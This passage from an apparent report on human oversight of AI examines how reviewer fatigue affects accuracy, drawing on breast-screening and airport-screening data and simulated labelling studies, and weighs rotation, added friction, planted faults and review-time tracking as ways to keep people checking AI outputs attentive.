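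Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve based on real readers, from a 1997 study of mammograms in which correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods. They acknowledge that the reader's performance was still simulated and that they assumed every image to be equally tiring. The much larger English and Norwegian records show a far smaller decline, and also a fall in false alarms, which a single figure for accuracy can't represent.

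*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) applies a similar idea to data labelling. A program chooses who should label each example, based on people's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This led to fewer labelling errors than ignoring mood and fatigue, but the labellers were simulated. The simulation assumed that fatigue lowers performance by 2% or 4%, so a method that accounts for fatigue should do better in it. Before using either method on people who check AI outputs, an organisation would need to measure how their accuracy changes, for example with planted faults.

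### Rotation, friction and review times

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate friction (steps that make people stop and think). It bases these recommendations on earlier research on automation and doesn't test them.

Rotating reviewers to a different task gives them a break from reviewing while they still get work done. Airport screeners already rotate, but Buser's results give little reason to think that moving them every 20 minutes improves detection. Rotation also wastes time when screeners work in a separate room and have to walk to and from the checkpoint. In the English breast-screening trial, reversing the order in which the second reader viewed cases didn't noticeably help either. Rotation might do more to reduce misplaced trust in the AI if the new reviewer hasn't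 yet got used to approving its work.

Extra effort can help or harm review, depending on which decision requires it. In the entropy model, having to type a correction after each rejection lowered the hit rate. Requiring the same effort for every approval would raise the hit rate from 70% to 77%, and false alarms from 4.0% to 5.8%. A clinic could ask the physician to mark the line in the patient's record that supports a draft before she sends it. The improvement in the hit rate is only a prediction, and reviewers might learn to mark any line that looks plausible.

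Organisations could also track review times, which are easy to record, and warn people who speed up. But the English breast-screening readers sped up with no detectable drop in the number of cancers they found, so a warning would have slowed them down for little benefit. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a draft open while they do something else. Review times would be more useful alongside results on planted faults, because an organisation could then see whether a particular reviewer misses more faults when working quickly.
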